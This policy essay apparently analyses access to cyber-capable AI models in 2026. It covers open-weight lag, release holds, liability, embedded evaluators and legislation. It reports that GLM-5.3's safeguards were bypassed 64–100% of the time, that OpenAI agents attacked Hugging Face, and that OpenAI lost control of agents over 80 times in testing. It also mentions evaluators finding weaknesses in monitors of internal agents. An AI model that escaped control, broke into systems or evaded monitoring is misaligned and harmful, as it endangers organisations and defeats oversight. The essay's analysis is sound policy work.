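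A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The American government also puts its own military bases at risk when it excludes allies. Ferren points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications. If a Japanese power company can't find the flaws in its control systems, the bases it supplies are exposed too.

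### Can an ally do without American models?

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that a country does not need to own a frontier model but does need a plan for losing access to one. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. If Washington cuts off a country's access, attackers can still use open-weight models or abuse ordinary commercial accounts, as the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 spying case did. The country's defenders would then face strong attacks without comparable tools.

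Training a rival model is out of reach for nearly every country. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper kinds of independence:

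| What a country can have | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign model |
| Control over its data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to its language and needs | Less than $10 million each | Neglect by foreign companies |
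| Its own testers and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

They want important organisations to have two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep a downloaded open-weight model that they regularly practise switching to. They also want allied governments to negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and remedies when access ends. In their view, producer countries should keep models available to allied cyber agencies and power companies even when they restrict access for everyone else.

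The best precedent for allied governments is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Allies might similarly doubt an American promise never to repeat the June directive, since a later administration could break it.

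The advice about suppliers is hard to follow because, in practice, a second producer country means China, and few American allies would want a Chinese company running a model that has access to their power grid's systems. Running a downloaded copy on local computers avoids much of that danger, though the copy may still contain hidden flaws. But defenders would then have roughly the same tool as many attackers, while a better American model could give them an advantage.

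Washington might also restrict the fallback, Chinese open-weight models. After reports in July that it was considering doing so, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and Woodward and Rogoyski say both companies were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives.

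Woodward and Rogoyski accept that export controls on AI may eventually fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, but argue that a country could still suffer for months or years in the meantime. They also admit that they are generalising from a single case. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so a small country should probably deal with unpatched systems and weak passwords before spending heavily on the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that basic security is the better use of scarce money, at least when the alternative is training a model.

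### How far behind the open-weight models are

Estimates of how long a restriction can hold depend partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. It matched each Chinese model with a closed one that had a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

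The evaluations used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones, with ten runs per model. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
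| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at cyber tasks. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also had only a few simulated networks, and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

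Every closed model in the comparison came out before Claude Mythos Preview, which was a much larger improvement than usual. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that improvement.

Developers' own claims are a poor substitute for such tests. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI, the American testing centre, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the centre's own programming test. CAISI put the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

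### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. In the joint British and American test reported by NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Given 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, it never built an exploit that could run an attacker's commands. The best American models did so for an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

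Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and delayed the release of its parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the controls 64% to 100% of the time. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the researchers also made an altered copy that refused less but could still do most normal tasks.

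The evidence on how far GLM-5.3 had caught up is mixed. Using the same 41 flaws in V8, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests and finds a longer lag.

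Other testers got very different results:

- **Long attacks.** The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.
- **Attacks with instructions.** The company Vals had models follow multi-stage instructions in simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced restricted cyber model, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports.
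- **Separate leads.** The security firm A Security gave its AI agents 100 leads to check in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws, more than any of five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The comparison left out Anthropic's models.

The open-weight models did best when someone else had divided up the work and worst when they had to plan a long attack themselves. This suggests they are already useful to a skilled hacker but less useful to a beginner who wants the model to do everything. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours of computing and only 20 minutes of human attention, though the humans presumably knew what to ask for.

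Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also be too high. When Irregular asked it to find flaws in open-source code, roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined relied partly on code the model had memorised, which a model can't do with a company's private software.

Low prices partly make up for lower ability. AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. Extra attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds, but not when it always gets stuck at the same step.

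By the time GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview on an exploit benchmark, the best closed models had improved further. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark in September. Defenders with Astra therefore still had an advantage, but hospitals that had not patched the flaws Mythos could find were exposed to anyone with GLM-5.3.

### Theft and copying

Instead of waiting for an open-weight model, attackers can use somebody else's account, as a small group reportedly did with Mythos Preview. Ferren reports that unauthorised access to restricted models was one reason the White House turned to restrictions in June. A developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but if hackers copied the model's parameters, the developer couldn't take them back or see how the hackers used them. The hackers would still need enough specialised chips to run the model.

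Distillation is slower and copies only what a model's answers reveal. If a developer's safeguards block requests for exploits, the copier collects few examples of exploits. A distilled model might therefore do well at ordinary programming but badly at attacks. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits.

The White House claimed in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's skill at security work. If he is right, limiting who can ask an American model for exploits would slow Chinese developers less than the White House assumed, because they can improve on what they copy.

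Chinese companies can also develop these abilities without copying. Ferren wants the Commerce Department to close the loopholes that let them obtain advanced American-designed chips. That could slow both copying and independent work without taking a model away from a hospital in France, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Is a short lead worth using?

Anthropic argues that Glasswing was worth it because defenders could find serious flaws before attackers had a similar model. Ferren also wants to use that lead for patching, but would give the model to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users get it too. The Stimson Center thinks controlling access takes money and attention away from patching. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget.

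Hugging Face is the best example of a defender that needed an open-weight model. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, Hugging Face first tried American frontier models for its defence and then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A ban on Chinese models would have taken that tool from an American company during an attack by American AI agents. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a ban would clearly hurt some defenders who obey the law, while criminals and foreign spies would probably ignore it.

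Patching speed matters most to whether a lead is long enough. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day of the lead, the software's maker takes the customary 90 days to fix it, and the median organisation takes another 43 days to install the patch. Half of organisations would still be exposed after 133 days. A four-month lead would end about 11 days before that point, and a seven-month lead about 80 days after it. For many organisations, then, a lead of four to seven months is worth having only if patching also speeds up.

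The case for restricting access to closed models also depends on how well attackers can use open-weight ones. In June Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, but also that many AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were poor. Reports of AI-assisted attacks in Britain rose sharply in November. If investigators found that most of those attacks relied on open-weight models, it would be hard to justify keeping defenders away from closed ones, whereas access controls would look more useful if attackers were mostly abusing closed models.

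It would also help to know how many flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed. A developer could find out by giving a model to half of a group of similar water companies and comparing how many flaws each half fixed over three months.

On present evidence, briefly restricting a model that is clearly ahead of the others seems justified, provided that many defenders get access to it and help with patching. Allied defenders should be among them. Giving a French hospital the model helps China's hackers only if they steal the hospital's access, and careful account checks can reduce that risk. The case for restricting a model weakens once attackers can download a similar one.

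### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 that includes AI incidents. The dialogue could be most useful after an accident. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take this for an American attack and respond in kind. A prompt call from American officials could prevent that, but only if the developer had told them what happened.

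A call would not help the hospital if its software remained unpatched. Advance notice of powerful open-weight releases would help defenders more, because software makers could prepare for a rush of reports and attacks. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that a Chinese developer may accept a short wait, although most organisations need much longer than that to install a patch. Both governments have reasons to keep their exchanges about incidents secret, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether the channel works.

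## Proposals to change the incentives: payment, liability and law

Most arrangements that developers and governments tried in 2026 did not change their incentives. Four problems remain: the revenue a developer loses by waiting, the harm it doesn't pay for, the information each side keeps from the other, and the advantage an intelligence agency gains from a model its targets lack. Each proposal below would affect at least one of these problems.

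### Paying developers to wait

A government could pay a developer to delay release. In the release game by Landolt and colleagues, if each week of delay costs the developer $100 million, the 24-week window costs it $2.4 billion and makes defenders about $7 billion better off. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm recovers only $0.7 billion of that cost, so it would need a payment of about $1.7 billion to be willing to wait.

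Society gains in this example, but a real government wouldn't know the numbers. The developer knows best what a delay costs, and it would have good reason to exaggerate. Anthropic may have been short of chips in April, in which case a payment would have bought a delay that would have happened anyway. A standing offer to pay for delays could also reward companies for building more dangerous models.

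Paying a developer to delay a model's release also gives the government a conflict of interest if the NSA can use the model while the public waits, because the delay extends the agency's period of exclusive use. No government is publicly known to have tried such a payment.

### Buying access and patches for defenders

Public money would probably do more good if it paid for defence during the delay. Suppose the government spent $100 million on access to the model for 5,000 water companies, or $20,000 each. That would help organisations that can't afford access themselves, whereas the same sum would cover only one week of the developer's losses in the example above. The government could also reserve computing capacity for them, which would have answered part of the objection the White House raised in April to a larger Project Glasswing.

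Patching also needs money, because a volunteer maintainer with 60 new bug reports gains little from a model that finds 60 more bugs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund the work of open-source maintainers, smaller businesses and local utilities, and that it require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and civilian networks. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes grants, training and technical help for state and local governments, and incentives for developers to prioritize important defenders.

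Developers have tried a version of this, through OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised help and Anthropic's credits and donations. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue in CyberScoop that companies can't take over a job that belongs to the government. They also recommend spending on testing how systems hold up under attack and on shortening recovery times, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. The federal government has mostly done the opposite by cutting CISA.

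Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from most of these subsidies, since grant money that a hospital spends on a model goes to the model's developer. A grant that the hospital could also spend on technicians would be better, because installing patches is the slowest step in fixing vulnerabilities. But it would not change when a developer releases its model.

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

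Liability directly affects the developer's decision about when to release a model. In the same game, a developer prefers the 24-week window to immediate release only if it bears more than about 34% of the harm. Courts may struggle to impose that much. If victims can trace only a fifth of attacks to a particular model, a developer that fully compensates them pays for 20% of the total harm. To reach 34%, courts would have to award 1.7 times the damage in each successful case.

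California is now trying part of this approach. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

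California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing past incidents. The state could allege many more violations. It also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, either of which could cost far more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

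Bonta's suit is about how OpenAI tested its own models, so even if he wins, the case might not settle who pays when a customer uses a released model to attack a hospital. Google told the Trump administration in March 2025 that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse by customers, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. That position suits a company that sells models to the public, but it has some merit. A developer can't foresee every use, and a court that held it liable for all misuse might keep useful models from defenders.

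### Insurance and safe harbours

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for some of the risk before any harm occurs. If an insurer thought a release had a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, it would charge at least $100 million for full cover. If better safeguards halved that chance, the premium could fall by $50 million, which would give the developer a reason to build them.

But insurers have little experience from which to estimate the 2%. They also rely on claims arriving separately, while one effective jailbreak could lead to attacks on thousands of organisations in the same week. An insurer would probably cap its cover, and victims would bear any losses above the cap that the developer couldn't pay.

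Stronger liability can also lead developers to disclose less. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI and now appears in a complaint against the company. The Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection that could stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its own report.

A second kind of safe harbour would protect developers that agree to delay releasing their models. A developer loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too, but such an agreement may break antitrust law. Congress could permit these agreements for a short period when independent testers have found a danger. Without that condition, the largest developers could use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or shutting out smaller competitors.

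California and Delaware have tried changing whom a company's directors must serve. Their attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. In principle, this stops directors from weighing what a delay would cost the company. But OpenAI says its mission includes making AI's benefits broadly available, so a director could still vote for an early release in good conscience.

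### Rules for a hold on release

Like the security experts who protested against the June directive, CSIS wants government reviews to be open, partly so that developers can predict them. A law could add a deadline and an appeal. For example:

1. The Commerce Department publishes the kinds of evidence that justify a hold.
2. In an emergency, it can stop a release or withdraw a model for seven days.
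3. Within two days it gives the developer written reasons, and shows any classified evidence to staff with security clearances.
4. Government testers check whether models already on the market can do the same thing.
5. To extend the hold, officials must persuade a judge or an independent panel.

Under these rules, the hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have ended on 19 June, 11 days sooner than it did, unless officials had won an extension. They would have had trouble getting one after tests showed that cheaper models could write the same exploit code.

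A fixed deadline can also be dangerous, because the panel might have to rule before testers had built a hard enough test. Officials could avoid the procedure by making an informal request, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The law would have to cover informal requests too, perhaps by requiring a written record and an end date.

Developers might not welcome such a law, because it would give the government an explicit power to stop releases, and Executive Order 14409 states that the order creates no such power. But the government used export controls to stop a release even without an explicit power. A law that limits the government's power and lets developers appeal seems better for them than leaving that power undefined, with no way to appeal.

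### Keeping testers apart from attackers

Congress could move the decision about which models need review from the NSA to a civilian tester such as CAISI. A House draft from June would establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, ten times the centre's current budget and slightly more than its British counterpart gets. CAISI would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, so it could never be fully independent of the agency.

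The government could also set up a board to decide who receives a dangerous model first, similar to the one that decides whether agencies disclose software flaws. The NSA might ask for 30 days of exclusive access to a model. CISA could object that power companies need it at once, and the Treasury could say the same of banks. The military and the intelligence agencies don't have a majority on the existing board, so they could lose a vote on a similar one.

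Every member of such a board would still answer to the same president, and the board would probably meet in secret. Publishing how many releases it had delayed, and for how long, would let Congress notice if delays grew longer. Developers and defenders should be able to submit evidence, since none of them would have a vote. The government hasn't announced such a board for access to models.

Just Security proposes limits on the attacks themselves in the new programme under which private companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminals. Senior officials would decide whether to certify an AI system as fit for the work, and would report each decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it to several congressional committees. The programme would also have a narrower list of targets, tamper-proof logs and stronger penalties for careless contractors. These rules would make accidents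 less likely, but they don't determine who should get a model first, and they wouldn't apply to the NSA's own operations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. This is meant to narrow the information gap, since a tester who sees only the finished model can miss what happened during training.

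Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Six staff members of the nonprofit METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

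These terms followed a dispute. As recently as 5 October, both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but the details that would help a competitor often also show how risky a model is.

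OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the agreements' limits.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
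| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
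| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they fall well short of the promise, partly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI calls the assessments a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow them in early 2027 with a study whose topics would include how test results affect release decisions, which is closer to what governments need to know about cyber-capable models.

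Outside reviewers can reach conclusions a company won't like. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updates* also describes three-week exercises at each company, in which testers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal AI agents.

But a reviewer who depends on a company's permission has reason to soften its criticism. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process without anyone announcing it.

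Money can compromise an evaluator too. Anthropic will pay Faculty to evaluate it, and Faculty is part of the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports on an open letter in which other evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it. METR has less of this problem because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

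Full access wouldn't solve every problem, because the science of evaluating models is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An embedded evaluator could more easily confirm that a company had ignored a warning than predict the next Hugging Face attack.

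### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September calls for each of its six signatories to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the arrangement. The controls are meant to prevent dangers such as models hacking other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so Google and OpenAI could both pass audits that measured different things.

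President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He created the task force a few days later, and its published description gave it no role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Two of its four leaders are the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief, whose agencies use these models. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

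The accord's first deadlines had not yet passed in early December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

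The companies gave up little by signing the accord. They choose their own auditors, and they can cite the accord when they argue against stricter rules. Still, the accord may make regulation easier, because a company that has promised audits will find it harder to call them unworkable. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord itself says its measures could become law.

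### State laws and the federal bill

The House draft of June would have required audits of developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Licensed auditors would have checked them every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Such an audit could have checked the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had only OpenAI's word for those safeguards.

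The draft's penalties reach $1 million per violation per day. If a rule with a 15-day deadline had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's notice would have been 14 days late and might have cost it $14 million. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report an incident, a fine of that size would lower the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile, but only from 25% to about 23%. The audits would probably matter more than the fines because they make discovery more likely.

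In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop models. The draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission objected within hours. A weak federal law could keep California from fixing the weaknesses in its own law. The draft would leave general consumer protection laws in place, so a suit like Bonta's might still be possible.

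Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk plans among the act's requirements, but not insurance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined bill. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said on 1 December that it was still unclear what the new majority would do about AI. Trump has ruled out federal regulation.

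OpenAI wants mandatory federal rules that override state laws. Such rules would also bind its competitors, so it would lose fewer customers by being cautious, and a large company can spread the expense of audits over more revenue than a small one can. OpenAI would also not have to deal with different laws in California and New York. Anthropic said in 2025 that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, which would require others to do what Anthropic already did. These motives don't make the companies wrong, but Congress should expect them to prefer rules they can already meet.

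### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Developer's delay cost | Unpriced harm | Information gap | Government's offensive interest | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for delay | Could close it | No effect | No effect | May worsen it | No known trial |
| Access and patching funds | Small help | Helps victims, but developers still don't pay | No effect | Leaves fewer flaws to exploit | Mostly company subsidies |
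| Liability and insurance | No effect | Could close much of it | May worsen it | No effect | California suit pending |
| Safe harbours | Helps if competitors wait together | May worsen it | Helps | No effect | Proposed in Australia for reports |
| Rules for holds | Limits long delays | No effect | Helps, through written reasons | Limits its influence | Not in force |
| Civilian testers and an access board | No effect | No effect | Helps | Limits its influence | NSA still decides which models qualify |
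| Embedded evaluators | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | Small help, if standards match | No effect | Helps a little | No effect | Auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Helps, because competitors face the same duties | Helps a little, through fines | Could close much of it | No effect | Introduced in July |

No proposal removes the conflict created by the government's interest in using models for attacks. Better rules could stop the NSA from deciding alone who gets a model, and faster patching would leave it fewer flaws to exploit. But the agency would still benefit whenever its targets stayed vulnerable, and it would still receive models for legitimate defensive testing. Congress could forbid it to use a model for attacks during a review and have someone outside the agency read the access logs. But the ban would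 end with the review, and the agency could then use the model against any target that hadn't yet installed the patches.
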